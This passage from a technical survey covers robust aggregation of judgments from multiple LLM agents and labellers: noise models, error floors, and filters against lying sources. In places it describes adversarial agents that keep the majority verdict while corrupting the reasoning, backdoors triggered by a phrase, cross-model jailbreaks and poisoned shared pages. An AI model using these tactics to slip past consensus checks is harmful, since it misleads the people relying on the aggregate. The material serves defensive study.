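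Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, measured how serious this problem is. Ten agents, two of them adversarial, judged 50 claims about climate. Each gave a verdict, cited evidence and explained its reasoning. The protocol searched for at least five answers with the same verdict and with embeddings within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central answer's embedding. The central answer matters because two answers can each be within 37 degrees of a third but 74 degrees from each other.

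The adversarial agents gave the same verdict as the honest majority but corrupted the reasoning. Some changed the scope of a conclusion, for example by altering its time span or a word like "some", and others substituted an argument that the evidence didn't support. Xu and colleagues tested ways of detecting 200 such answers among 400 honest ones. They compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a random corrupted answer is rated more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. Distance between embeddings reached 0.62 to 0.74, depending on the attack. A much simpler test, which compares an answer's words with those used in most other answers, reached 0.87 to 0.98. With a threshold that rejects 5% of honest answers, embedding distance caught 0 to 8% of the attacks and word overlap caught 38 to 80%.

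Embeddings did badly because honest agents phrase their reasoning differently. In a pilot with ten claims, 10% of the honest answers were more than 57 degrees from the centre, while the median attack was 33 to 49 degrees away. Any radius that includes 90% of the honest answers therefore also includes most of the attacks.

Shorter answers removed most of this variation. In a test on eight claims, limiting answers to six words reduced the median honest distance from 0.430 to 0.020 radians, while the attacks stayed at about 0.7. At that length the honest answers are almost identical strings, so an ordinary text comparison is enough. Where a question allows it, asking agents for a number or a short phrase is more reliable than comparing paragraphs.

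A word-overlap test could miss an adversary that copies the honest agents' vocabulary but reverses what they say. Xu and colleagues did not test this attack, and all the attacks they did test came from one small model, GPT-4o mini. The test also measures conformity, so ten agents that make the same unsupported claim pass it easily.

In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) let agents revise their answers before checking for agreement. In their protocol, Aegean, a leader collects the answers, sends them to every agent, and asks for new ones. The leader accepts an answer once at least α agents give an equivalent one and this agreement lasts for β rounds. Within a round, Aegean compares answers by exact match or embedding similarity. Across rounds, it uses exact match, a language model as judge, or both.

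The second condition keeps the system from accepting an early majority that later dissolves. In one example, three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, then answer 13, 17 and 13 after reading one another's reasoning. The correct answer is 13. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three agents with α = 2 were right 85% of the time when the system required one round of agreement and about 98% when it required two. Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster than a system that waits for every agent in every round, with accuracy within 2.5 percentage points. However, these experiments provide little evidence about free text, because most of the answers were numbers or multiple-choice letters.

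Ruan and colleagues prove that the accepted answer is at least as good as the best initial answer from some majority of the agents. The proof assumes that agents may crash but never lie, and that an agent's revised answer is always at least as good as the best one it has seen. Their data suggest that the second assumption is too strong. DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of a set of competition problems. After seeing its solutions, the weaker Llama 3.1-8B improved from 3% to 54%, but under the assumption it would have reached at least 70%.

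### Common ground without a line

The proportional veto core of Chooi and colleagues uses only each agent's ranking of the statements, so it needs no coordinates. In the example with five agents, suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and A, B, C and D are equally common. The three agents that care about publication are 60% of the panel, so they can block a statement if they all prefer more than 45% of the alternatives to it. They all prefer A and D, which make up 50%, to both B and C. The core therefore excludes B and C, which the consensus interval wrongly included.

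The mix of statements still matters. If B and C make up 80% of the statements and A and D only 20%, the three agents can no longer block anything on their own. Chooi and colleagues defend this dependence with the example of a language model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority. The insults are so rare among the alternatives that even a small minority can block them. Under the Schulze method, a standard voting rule, the insult could win if a slight majority preferred it.

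The algorithm has two steps. It draws a large number of statements, for example from a language model, and then repeatedly picks a random agent and deletes that agent's least favourite statement until one remains. With probability at least 1 − δ, the survivor is in the core with tolerance ε if the number of statements drawn is

(8/ε²) · ln( (32/(ε²δ)) · ln(32/(ε²δ)) ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 10,800 statements and as many deletions, regardless of the panel's size. Thirty statements would contain a member of the core with 95% probability, but identifying it takes far more. Each deletion requires an agent to find the worst of up to 10,800 statements. If agents can compare only two at a time, the total is about 58 million comparisons. The guarantee also assumes that every agent has a consistent ranking, which language models with cyclic preferences lack.

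Much smaller samples were enough in the simulations. Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on six topics, giving each rule a sample of 20 of 100 simulated voters and 20 of 100 statements. They then measured the smallest tolerance at which the chosen statement belonged to the core of the full population. A veto rule similar to their algorithm averaged at most 0.0014 on every topic, while plurality voting averaged between 0.013 and 0.087. They also had GPT write a common-ground statement directly, which worked well for a mixed population. For conservative voters on abortion, however, GPT's statements averaged between 0.11 and 0.28, depending on how much information about the voters GPT received, compared with 0.0013 for the veto rule.

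## Random errors in the reports

Random errors can reverse some of the votes from which a learner computes the consensus interval. The harm depends on whether the errors are spread evenly across agents and issues, and on whether an agent repeats its error when asked again.

### Independent flips

Angluin and Laird's *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988) introduced the standard model of random errors. Every example has a correct label, but the learner sees the opposite label with probability η, independently of the other examples. The rate η must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information.

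To apply the model to votes, write an approval as +1 and a rejection as −1. A vote v keeps its sign with probability 1 − η and changes it with probability η, so its expected value is

(1 − η)v − ηv = (1 − 2η)v.

Adding the votes of all the agents gives an expected net agreement of (1 − 2η)l(x). In the example with five reported intervals, four agents accept 17 and one rejects it, so l(17) = 3. With η = 0.2, the expected counts are 4 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 3.4 approvals and 1.6 rejections, a net agreement of 1.8, which is 0.6 × 3. The factor is the same at every issue, so it also multiplies Φ(I) for every interval I, and the best interval is still [13, 21].

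The errors make it harder to find, though. Three of the five agents accept 13, but with η = 0.2 a majority of the reported votes go against it 35% of the time. A difference of ε between two intervals shrinks to (1 − 2η)ε. Since sample sizes grow as 1/ε², the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many issues, which is 2.8 times as many for η = 0.2, 25 times for 0.4 and 100 times for 0.45.

This result follows from Blair and colleagues' theorem if we replace ε with (1 − 2η)ε, though they do not prove it themselves. The proof still works because noisy scores also lie between −n and n, and the pseudo-dimension is still 2. For an error of 0.1 per agent, the number of issues rises from about 64,000 to about 187,000, slightly more than 2.8 times because ε also appears inside a logarithm. The shorter argument that needed only 6,640 issues no longer applies, because it requires the agents' exact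 intervals.

The flips must be independent across issues, but need not be across agents. If a fault reversed all five votes on a randomly chosen fifth of the issues, the expected net agreement would still be 0.6 l(x), and the bound would still hold.

If agents' errors are independent each time they are asked, the learner could also ask about the same issue more than once. Asking three times and keeping the majority answer lowers η from 0.2 to 0.104, so the learner needs 1.6 times as many issues as without noise. But this takes 4.8 times as many questions, while asking once about each of a larger number of issues takes 2.8 times as many. Repetition is more useful in the adaptive search for the ends of an agent's interval. Even with η = 0.01, a search of 30 questions is free of errors only 74% of the time. Asking each question three times and keeping the majority answer raises this to 99%.

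Angluin and Laird make a similar argument for classification in general. A rule that mislabels a fraction d of examples disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d.

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees least often, so the learner can still choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. The learner doesn't need to know η in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate among the rules is an estimate of η. Finding this rule is computationally hard for some classes of rules, but for intervals Kadane's algorithm works as before. With enough examples, the learner can reach any accuracy, which is not possible when an adversary chooses the errors.

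### Error rates that vary

If each agent has its own error rate η꜀, its expected vote is (1 − 2η꜀) times its true vote, so unreliable agents count for less. Suppose three agents accept [0, 4] and flip 40% of their votes, while two accept [6, 10] and flip 5%. Most agents accept [0, 4], where net agreement is 1. The first three have a weight of 0.2 each and the other two a weight of 0.9 each, so the expected score is −1.2 in [0, 4] and +1.2 in [6, 10]. The learner therefore returns [6, 10], which most agents reject, and adding more issues makes this outcome more certain. This weighting may help in finding the truth, but not in finding what most agents accept.

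If the learner knows the rates, dividing each agent's vote by 1 − 2η꜀ removes the bias. But each vote from the first three agents then counts as +5 or −5. The scores range from −17.2 to 17.2 instead of −5 to 5, so the learner needs about 12 times as many issues.

Error rates that vary by issue do less harm as long as they stay below one half. The expected score at x is then (1 − 2η(x))l(x), which has the same sign as l(x). In the example with five intervals, net agreement is positive exactly on [13, 21], so the consensus interval doesn't change. The consensus interval can change when it includes a gap. Three agents that reported [0, 20], [0, 10] and [14, 20] had the consensus interval [0, 20], because the stretch above 14 added 0.3 and the gap subtracted only 0.2. If the agents flip 40% of their votes above 14 and none below, the stretch above 14 adds only 0.06, and the consensus interval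 becomes [0, 10].

A low average error rate does not ensure that a learner finds the correct set if the rate exceeds one half on some issues. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, a and b, which both belong in the correct set. Item a makes up 10% of the examples and has the wrong label 60% of the time. Item b makes up 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. The correct set disagrees with the labels at the average error rate, 49.2%. The set that contains only b disagrees at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2%, so a learner that minimises disagreements wrongly leaves out a.

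A tendency to say yes can also make an issue that most agents reject look accepted. Suppose agents reverse 5% of their approvals and 30% of their rejections. The expected net agreement in their reports is then 0.65 l(x) + 0.25n. With five agents, an issue that two accept and three reject has a true net agreement of −1 but an expected reported value of +0.6, so the consensus interval grows from [13, 21] to [12, 22]. Language models can have a strong bias of this kind. In just over half of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons between two models' answers, the two models' rates of accepting false claims added up to more than 100%.

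When both error rates are known, *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) equalizes them by reversing some of the more common kind of answer at random. Here, turning 20% of the recorded approvals into rejections makes both error rates 24%. For net agreement, subtracting 0.25n from every score is better because it removes the bias without adding noise.

### Errors that an agent repeats

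Repeating a question helps only if the errors are independent, and errors across runs of one language model are only partly independent. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) covers 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. It separates the variation between problems from the variation between runs on the same problem. Repetition can remove only the variation between runs, which was about a quarter of the total variance for the median model and ranged from about 5% to 42% across models.

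Wrong answers also tend to coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of math problems, two wrong answers to the same problem were identical 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. This rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on planning tasks. A vote among the model's samples chose a wrong plan on 25 tasks, and a fresh set of samples chose the same wrong plan on 24 of them.

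A bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) describes what a vote among runs achieves. Suppose a model has A possible answers to a question, and its most frequent answer is more probable than any other by at least γ. A vote among K independent runs returns that answer with probability at least

1 − (A − 1) exp(−Kγ²/2).

The bound is the same whether the model's most common answer is right or wrong. If there are four possible answers, and the model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 30%, then 205 runs are enough to return that wrong answer with 95% probability.

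The model with a single flip rate fits repeated runs badly, because the rate is close to zero on some questions and above one half on others.

A learner can sometimes overcome repeated errors by asking about new examples. In Heinecke and Reyzin's model, a worker always gives the same answer to the same question, so asking again is useless. But its mistakes are scattered at random over the questions, and no simple rule fits these mistakes better than the correct rule does. A learner could therefore find the correct rule from a single worker with an error rate below one half. Mistakes that form a pattern are harder to handle, such as those of an agent that misplaces the start of a range.

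### Noisy copies of one correct answer

Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*, study agents who hold noisy copies of one correct concept, a rule that labels every issue. They had in mind people who help set moral policies for machines, such as how to choose between patients who need a kidney. Each agent's copy is drawn independently of the others, and the agent answers every question according to it. The learner asks each agent about randomly drawn issues and tries to recover the correct concept exactly.

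Suppose the correct concept is the interval [10, 20] and one agent's copy is [12, 22]. The agent rejects 11 however often it is asked. A thousand more questions would locate the ends of its interval precisely, at 12 and 22, but only agents with different copies can provide evidence that the correct ends are 10 and 20.

Zhang and Conitzer prove two general theorems for a finite set C of possible concepts. The distance between two concepts is the probability that they label a random issue differently.

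In the first theorem, the learner pools all the answers and picks the concept that conflicts with the fewest. This concept is correct with probability at least 1 − δ under the following conditions:

- An agent's copy is, on average, closer to the correct concept than to any other, by a margin of at least g.
- The distance between a copy and any fixed concept does not vary too much. Formally, it is sub-Gaussian with parameter β, which always holds for β = 1/2.
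- The number of agents is at least of order β² log(|C|/δ)/g², and the total number of answers is at least of order log(|C|/δ)/g².

With enough agents, the learner needs to ask each only one question. If the copies are all close to the correct concept, β is small and the learner can ask fewer agents more questions each, but never fewer than the minimum number of agents.

The consensus interval is also the interval that conflicts with the fewest votes, so the first condition shows when it should match both the truth and the agents' opinions. The sample sizes do not apply directly here, because Blair and colleagues ask every agent about the same issues, whereas here each agent receives its own issues.

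In the second theorem, the learner first works out each agent's concept and then takes a majority vote among these concepts at every point. This method has different conditions:

- The number of possible issues, |D|, is finite.
- Any two concepts differ with probability at least a, which is greater than zero.
- At every point, an agent's copy gives the correct label with probability at least 1/2 + θ.
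- The number of agents is at least of order log(|D|/δ)/θ², and each answers a number of questions of order log(|C| log|D|/(θδ))/a.

For example, let the issues be the whole numbers from 0 to 50 and the correct interval [10, 20]. Suppose each end of an agent's copy is off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability. Three-fifths of copies correctly include 10 and three-fifths correctly exclude 9. The same holds at the other end, so θ = 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote of 347 such agents is right on all 51 issues with at least 95% probability.

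If the copies instead start 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 places too late, only a fifth of them include 10. The condition fails, and the majority vote converges to a start of 12 as the number of agents grows. Zhang and Conitzer mention an extreme case in which the noise always turns the correct concept into the same wrong one. All the agents then agree, and neither theorem applies.

They also compare the methods in a setting where each issue has n attributes. Here n counts attributes, as in their paper, not agents. One of their examples is an exam with n true-or-false questions. Each judge has an answer key in which every entry is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The judge passes an exam paper if its answers match more than half of the key. The learner has to reconstruct the correct key from only the exam papers and the verdicts.

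A method designed for this setting checks, for each exam question, whether answering "true" or "false" is associated with passing. A single entry in the answer key decides the verdict on only about one paper in √n, so detecting its effect takes a number of verdicts proportional to n. Getting all the entries right at once adds a factor of log n, so the method needs on the order of n log n verdicts in total.

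The general theorems give larger numbers. There are 2ⁿ possible keys, so log|C| is proportional to n, and the margin g is proportional to 1/√n. The total for pooling is therefore of order n/g² = n². For the majority method, θ is also proportional to 1/√n, so it needs about n² judges. The learner needs about n^(3/2) graded papers from each judge to learn that judge's key, so the total is of order n^(7/2), up to logarithms. For an exam with 100 questions, and ignoring constants, the three totals are about 460, 10,000 and 10 million. These are upper bounds, and the two general methods may need less in practice.

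Even if the learner could read every judge's complete key, it would need at least on the order of log(n/δ)/(1 − 2η)² judges. (Zhang and Conitzer write the flip rate as η/2, so their factor is (1 − η)².) If η = 0.2, a learner with only one judge would get about 20 of 100 entries wrong, however many papers that judge graded. A majority vote on each entry across 43 fully known keys would get all 100 right with 95% probability.

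Repeated runs of one language model count as a single agent in this setting, because they share one noisy copy. Different models count as different agents, but the theorems require their copies to be independent, which is at best approximately true. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activations, they found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

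### Collecting labels while learning

The majority method needs many labels because it gathers them all before it starts learning the correct rule. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that needs fewer because it alternates between gathering labels and learning. In the paper's basic model, at least 70% of a very large pool of labellers are always correct, and the rest may answer in any way. The correct rule belongs to a known class, and the learner can efficiently find a rule in that class that fits a set of correct labels.

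The obvious approach is to label each example by a majority vote of randomly chosen labellers and then train on the results. This requires every label to be correct, so the number of votes per example grows with the number of examples. If 70% of labellers are perfect and the overall failure probability is 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives 153 votes per example for 10,000 examples and 211 for a million.

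Awasthi and colleagues use careful majority votes only on small sets of examples, in three stages:

1. The learner trains a rough rule, h₁, on a small set. To reach a final error of ε, h₁ needs an error of only √ε/2, which is 5% when ε is 1%.
2. It looks for examples that h₁ gets wrong. For each example in a large set, it asks one random labeller after another and drops the example as soon as a majority of the answers agrees with h₁. If h₁ is right, this takes 2.5 answers or fewer on average. If h₁ is wrong, the example survives with a probability of at least 4/7. The learner then labels the survivors carefully, along with some ordinary examples, and trains h₂ on a mixture in which half the examples are mistakes of h₁.
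3. It trains h₃ on examples where h₁ and h₂ disagree.

The final answer is the majority vote of the three rules. If each rule has an error of at most p on the examples it was meant for, the majority vote has an error of at most 3p² − 2p³. For p = 5%, that is about 0.7%. Most examples need only a few answers, so the average number of answers per example stays constant as the dataset grows, at least when ε is small enough. Each labeller answers only one question.

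If fewer than half of the labellers are perfect, a majority vote can be wrong, and the learner needs help from an expert. It looks for an example on which the labellers are split, asks the expert for the correct label, and from then on uses only the labellers who got that example right. If a share s of the labellers is perfect, the learner needs at most 2/s expert answers. When s is 40%, it needs only one.

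Learning the correct rule is much harder when no labeller is perfect, but the learner can still find the good labellers if they are a majority. Suppose good labellers err on at most 5% of examples and bad ones on at least 20%. Two good labellers then disagree on at most 10% of examples, whereas a good one and a bad one disagree on at least 15%. The learner links labellers that disagree on less than 12.5% of a sample, and with high probability the largest linked group contains exactly the good ones. But the learner cannot correct mistakes that all the good labellers share.

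Heinecke and Reyzin replace the perfect labellers with ones that make random errors. They show that the method of Awasthi and colleagues still works if the share of such labellers, multiplied by their average accuracy, is above one half. At 80% accuracy, a share of 80% is enough (0.64), but a share of 60% is not (0.48). They also propose a simpler method that labels a small test set by majority vote, uses it to find the best workers, and gives them the remaining work. If the average worker's error rate η is 40% and the best worker's is 10%, relying on the best worker lowers the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² from 25 to 1.6.

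Runs of one language model cannot serve as the pool of labellers in these methods, because a majority vote among them repeats the model's usual mistakes. If h₁ has learned the same mistake that the vote makes on an example, the second stage will usually drop that example.

A group of different models is closer to what the methods require, and the limit of one question per labeller is unnecessary because a model can answer thousands. But the share of models that are perfect on a whole subject may well be zero, so looking for the best models is more realistic than relying on a perfect majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%. A test set labelled by that vote would have favoured models that share the majority's mistakes, so finding the best model would have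 required correct answers from another source.

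## Adversarial reports

When errors are random, a learner needs more data but can still reach any accuracy. When an adversary chooses the errors and controls a fixed share of the examples in one pool, some error remains however large the pool is.

### The error floor

Learning theory has two standard models of such an adversary. In malicious noise, each example comes from the adversary with probability η, and the adversary chooses both the issue and its label. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let this adversary know the correct rule, the distribution of issues and the internal state of the learner. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) introduced nasty noise in *PAC learning with nasty noise*. In this model, the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace, and it replaces a fraction η of them on average.

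Kearns and Li prove that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if η is less than ε/(1 + ε), so it cannot guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). For nasty noise, the lower bound is 2η. With η = 10%, the two bounds are 11.1% and 20%.

The reason is that the adversary can make two different rules produce the same data. Suppose issues are whole numbers and the correct rule is to approve either [1, 5] or [1, 4], so that the rules differ only on issue 5. One issue in nine is a 5. A malicious adversary with 10% of the examples always submits issue 5 with the wrong label. The other 90% of examples are correct, and a ninth of those, or 10% of the total, also concern issue 5. The learner sees this mixture:

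- 80% are correct examples of other issues.
- 10% are issue 5 with the label "approved".
- 10% are issue 5 with the label "rejected".

The mixture is the same whichever rule is correct, so a larger sample cannot break the tie. Any label the learner picks for issue 5 is wrong under one of the two rules, and under that rule the learner errs on a ninth of all issues.

A nasty adversary can create the same tie when 20% of issues are 5s, by flipping the labels on half of them. A malicious adversary cannot, because chance decides which examples it replaces, and most of those are not 5s. Correctly labelled 5s would make up 18% of the examples the learner sees, and wrongly labelled 5s would make up 10%.

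In the first example, a learner can halve its worst-case error by tossing a coin whenever issue 5 comes up. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) works out how much such randomness helps in general. The table gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee.

| Adversary | Fixed rule | Randomised rule | Both at η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | half of η/(1 − η) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
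| Nasty | 2η | 1.5η | 20% and 15% |
| Nasty, learner knows how often each issue occurs | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |
| Nasty, labels only | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |

The last row applies when a collector draws the issues itself and the adversary can change only the answers. For a fixed rule, this restriction does not lower the floor. In every row, a learner with enough data can get arbitrarily close to the floor if the class has a finite VC dimension, as intervals do. For fixed rules, ordinary empirical risk minimisation is enough.

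Contradictory labels contain some information, because when the correct rule has no exceptions, at least one of two conflicting examples must come from the adversary. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, construct problems in which an efficient learner that uses conflicting pairs tolerates more malicious noise than any efficient learner that ignores them. Net agreement ignores these pairs, since an approval and a rejection of the same issue cancel out. A collector that also knows who sent each report can do much better.

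### Using the source of each report

Konstantinov and colleagues assume that each of n agents labels its own set of m issues, that the learner knows which agent sent each report, and that fewer than half of the agents are adversarial and may submit anything. The error floor then disappears, and the learner approaches the best hypothesis in the class as m grows, even if the adversarial fraction f/n stays fixed at, say, 30%.

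The learner works in three steps:

1. For each pair of agents, it finds the hypothesis whose error rates on the two agents' reports differ the most. This largest difference is the discrepancy between the agents.
2. It trusts an agent whose discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold.
3. It pools the reports of all trusted agents and runs empirical risk minimisation on them.

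In the example with issue 5, suppose one of ten agents is the liar and the correct rule is "approve [1, 5]". This rule matches every honest agent's reports and contradicts every report from a liar that only submits "5, rejected". The discrepancy between the liar and an honest agent is 1, the maximum, so the learner drops the liar. A more careful liar answers correctly except on issue 5, which reduces the discrepancy to about 1/9. For the 1,326 intervals with whole-number ends between 0 and 50, the threshold falls below 1/9 at about 2,250 reports per agent.

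To state the guarantee, let u(m, δ) be the uniform-convergence gap: with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample error of every hypothesis is within u(m, δ) of its true error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the learner's result exceeds the lowest error in the class by at most

2u((n − f)m, δ/2) + 6(f/n) · u(m, δ/(2n)).

The first term is the loss the learner would incur with only the honest reports, and the second is the effect of liars that pass the filter. The honest agents' error estimates are probably all within 2u of one another, so the learner trusts all of these agents. A trusted liar must be within 2u of at least half of the other agents, and therefore of at least one honest agent. That honest agent's estimate is within u of the true error, so the liar's is off by at most 3u. Liars make up at most f/n of the trusted pool, so they shift the pooled estimate by at most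 3(f/n)u. Choosing the hypothesis with the lowest estimated error can double this, which gives 6(f/n)u.

This bound is for a fixed-set adversary, which controls certain agents before it sees any data, such as an attacker who has tampered with one company's models. A flexible-set adversary reads all the reports before choosing which f agents to take over. The honest reports must then be representative for every possible choice of n − f agents, so the δ/2 in the first term is divided by the number of such choices. Konstantinov and colleagues' learner is the same in both cases and does not need to know f.

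With δ = 0.05 and the same 1,326 intervals, the bounds come out as follows for a fixed-set adversary.

| Agents | Liars | Reports per agent | Total reports | Maximum excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 6.6% |
| 100 | 30 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 3 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |

A flexible-set adversary raises the first figure only to 6.9%. The bound falls by more than two thirds when each agent gives ten times as many reports, but hardly at all when there are ten times as many agents.

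An honest agent that learns alone from 10,000 examples has a bound of 4.7%. Joining a group of ten improves the bound to 3.2% if the group has one liar, but worsens it if there are three. Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that honest parties benefit from sharing data even when some participants are malicious, but by these bounds they benefit only when the liars are a fairly small minority.

The learner must know which source sent each report. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that if a learner merges all reports into one pool, some fixed-set adversary can push its error above (f/n)/(8(1 − f/n)) with probability over 1/20, for any number of reports. As in the example with issue 5, the liars count how often a rare issue appears in the honest reports and add the same number of wrong labels, so the merged data are the same whichever of the two rules is true.

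The theorem makes the strong assumption that all honest agents' reports come from one distribution. Repeated runs of one model on factual questions might satisfy this, but agents with different opinions do not. For example, honest agents that approve [10, 20] and [14, 24] disagree about 12 however many questions they answer. As m grows, the threshold shrinks until the filter treats their reports as too different to match. The method is therefore better suited to questions with one correct answer than to finding common ground.

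### Many agents, one question each

When each agent submits only one report, the filter has almost nothing to compare. If liars can choose which issues they report on, the agents form one pool with η = f/n, and the error floor applies again. With 10% liars, the floor is 11.1% regardless of the number of agents.

A larger m reduces the error an adversary can force but does not eliminate it. Konstantinov and colleagues show that for any fixed m, an adversary can cause an error above (f/n)/(8m) with probability over 1/20, however many agents there are. The liars choose an issue so rare that only a few honest agents have seen it. They copy each of those agents' full set of reports and flip the label on that one issue. The learner cannot tell which agent in each resulting pair is honest. Adding agents at the same f/n does not help, because the number of honest agents who have seen the issue and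 the number of liars available to copy them grow at the same rate.

These attacks work only if the liars choose which issues they answer, and a collector can prevent that by assigning issues at random. If a fixed set of liars makes up 10% of the agents, on average only 10% of the answers to any issue, including issue 5, come from liars. When all honest agents answer correctly, the correct rule beats every clearly worse rule once there are enough answers, and the learner can reach any accuracy with one question per agent. This is why the crowd-labelling method of Awasthi and colleagues can work with one question per labeller. The argument fails if the adversary sees the assignments before deciding which agents to take over, because it can then take over half of the agents that received issue 5, and the floor is 2η again. A collector should therefore keep the assignments secret until the answers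 are in.

### What liars can do to a consensus interval

Blair and colleagues assume truthful votes and give no bound for liars, but a bound follows from their definitions. Let Φ_H(I) be the score of an interval I when only the honest agents' votes count. Let I be the interval with the highest Φ_H, and J the interval that scores highest when all votes count. At an issue that lies in both intervals or in neither, the liars' votes affect both scores equally. At an issue that lies in only one, they can shift the comparison by at most f votes. Since J wins the comparison on all votes,

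Φ_H(I) − Φ_H(J) ≤ f · P(an issue lies in exactly one of I and J) ≤ f.

The liars can therefore reduce the result's honest agreement by at most f net votes. The same argument applies to the scores in any sample, for any m, and sampling error adds to this loss. For 100 agents, including 10 liars, 64,000 issues guarantee a loss of at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 per agent, and 274,000 issues guarantee at most 0.2. More issues reduce only the sampling error, so the bound never falls below 0.1.

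Ten liars among 100 agents can reverse the result. Suppose the 90 honest agents split 49 to 41 in favour of every issue, a net agreement of 8, so that their consensus is the whole line. If the 10 liars reject everything, net agreement falls to −2 on every issue, and the algorithm returns a single point. If the honest split is 41 to 49 instead, 10 liars who approve everything turn −8 into +2, and the consensus interval covers a line that most honest agents reject. When the honest agents split 50 to 40, the liars can bring every score to exactly zero, where a single point ties with the whole line. The loss is then the full 10 votes, so the bound cannot be improved.

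Liars do much less harm when honest agents agree strongly. They can't change the sign of net agreement at any issue where the honest margin is larger than f. In the example with five reported intervals, suppose the fifth agent is a liar that can vote as it likes on each issue. Whatever the liar does, the consensus interval starts between 12 and 13 and ends between 21 and 22, but there is no such limit on the averaged interval.

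If the collector has an upper limit on f, it can protect against false approvals by accepting only issues with a net agreement above f. With f = 1, this leaves [14, 20] in the five-agent example, and a majority of the honest agents approves each issue in that range, whichever agent is the liar. The higher threshold makes false rejections more effective, because an issue is certain to pass only if its margin among honest agents exceeds 2f. With 90 honest agents and 10 liars, the honest agents must favor the issue by at least 56 to 34.

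### Planted statements

On platforms such as Polis, where participants write the statements, an adversary can also change the consensus without casting false votes, by submitting statements that shift the distribution of issues, P.

The three agents from earlier approve [0, 20], [0, 10] and [14, 20]. When issues are spread evenly, the whole range scores 0.6 and [0, 10] scores 0.5, so the consensus interval is [0, 20]. If an adversary plants statements between 10 and 14, where two of the three agents disapprove, and these make up a share q of all statements, the whole range scores 0.6(1 − q) − q and [0, 10] scores 0.5(1 − q). The second score is higher when q exceeds 1/11, so slightly more than one planted statement for every ten genuine ones removes half of the consensus interval.

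The argument for liars also limits the loss from planted issues. If a share q of the issues the collector uses to score intervals is planted, the result can lose at most nq/(1 − q) net votes on the genuine issues, or about 0.11 per agent when q = 10%. The factor q/(1 − q) matches the malicious-noise floor for a similar reason, since the planted issues have to outweigh a difference among the genuine ones.

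Planted examples with correct labels do less harm in ordinary classification. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) study an adversary that looks at a clean sample and adds any number of correctly labelled examples. These additions hurt some of the best methods for clean data. One method that relies on the examples being interchangeable can have an error of 1/4, even for a class with VC dimension 1. Empirical risk minimisation keeps its usual guarantee, because the correct rule still makes no mistakes on the enlarged sample.

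Finding a consensus interval is also empirical risk minimisation, but when agents disagree, no interval fits every vote, and which mistakes matter most depends on P. Planting statements works best when opinion is divided, because if all agents approved the same interval, that interval would have the highest score for every P that covers it, and planted statements would be harmless.

One defence is to draw an author at random and then draw one of that author's statements. A participant who writes a thousand statements has no more weight than one who writes only one, and f dishonest authors out of n control at most f/n of P. The defence works only if each author is a different participant.

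### What counts as fewer than half

All these bounds depend on f, which is hard to count when agents share weaknesses. Suppose a panel has 60 runs of one model, 25 of a second and 15 of a third. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the first model, so that a certain phrase triggers a chosen answer, controls 60 of the 100 agents. If each run counts as a source, the theorem of Konstantinov and colleagues no longer applies, even though only one of the three models is compromised, because its condition concerns the number of sources. Treating each model as one source restores an honest majority but leaves only three sources.

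Different models can fail together too. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, point out that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor separately in many models, whereas some jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) work on many models at once. Similarly, if all 100 agents search the web and rely on the same poisoned page, f may be 100 even though nobody has tampered with any model. Bad behaviour can also spread between agents that read one another's answers.

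A safer way to choose f is to list what an attacker could compromise, such as a model, a provider, a document or a shared prompt, and count the agents that depend on each. To withstand the compromise of any one item, f must be at least the largest of these counts. To withstand two at once, f must be at least the largest number of agents an attacker could affect by compromising two items.

If liars may be the majority, the reports alone cannot identify the honest agents. With 30 honest agents and 70 liars, the liars can form two groups of 35, each as consistent as the honest group. A learner can still return a short list with one candidate for each group, an approach called *list-decodable learning*. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) describes how to select from the list using a small amount of trusted data. Earlier methods produced lists of low accuracy, which also limited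 the accuracy of the final answer.

### Consensus sampling for generated text

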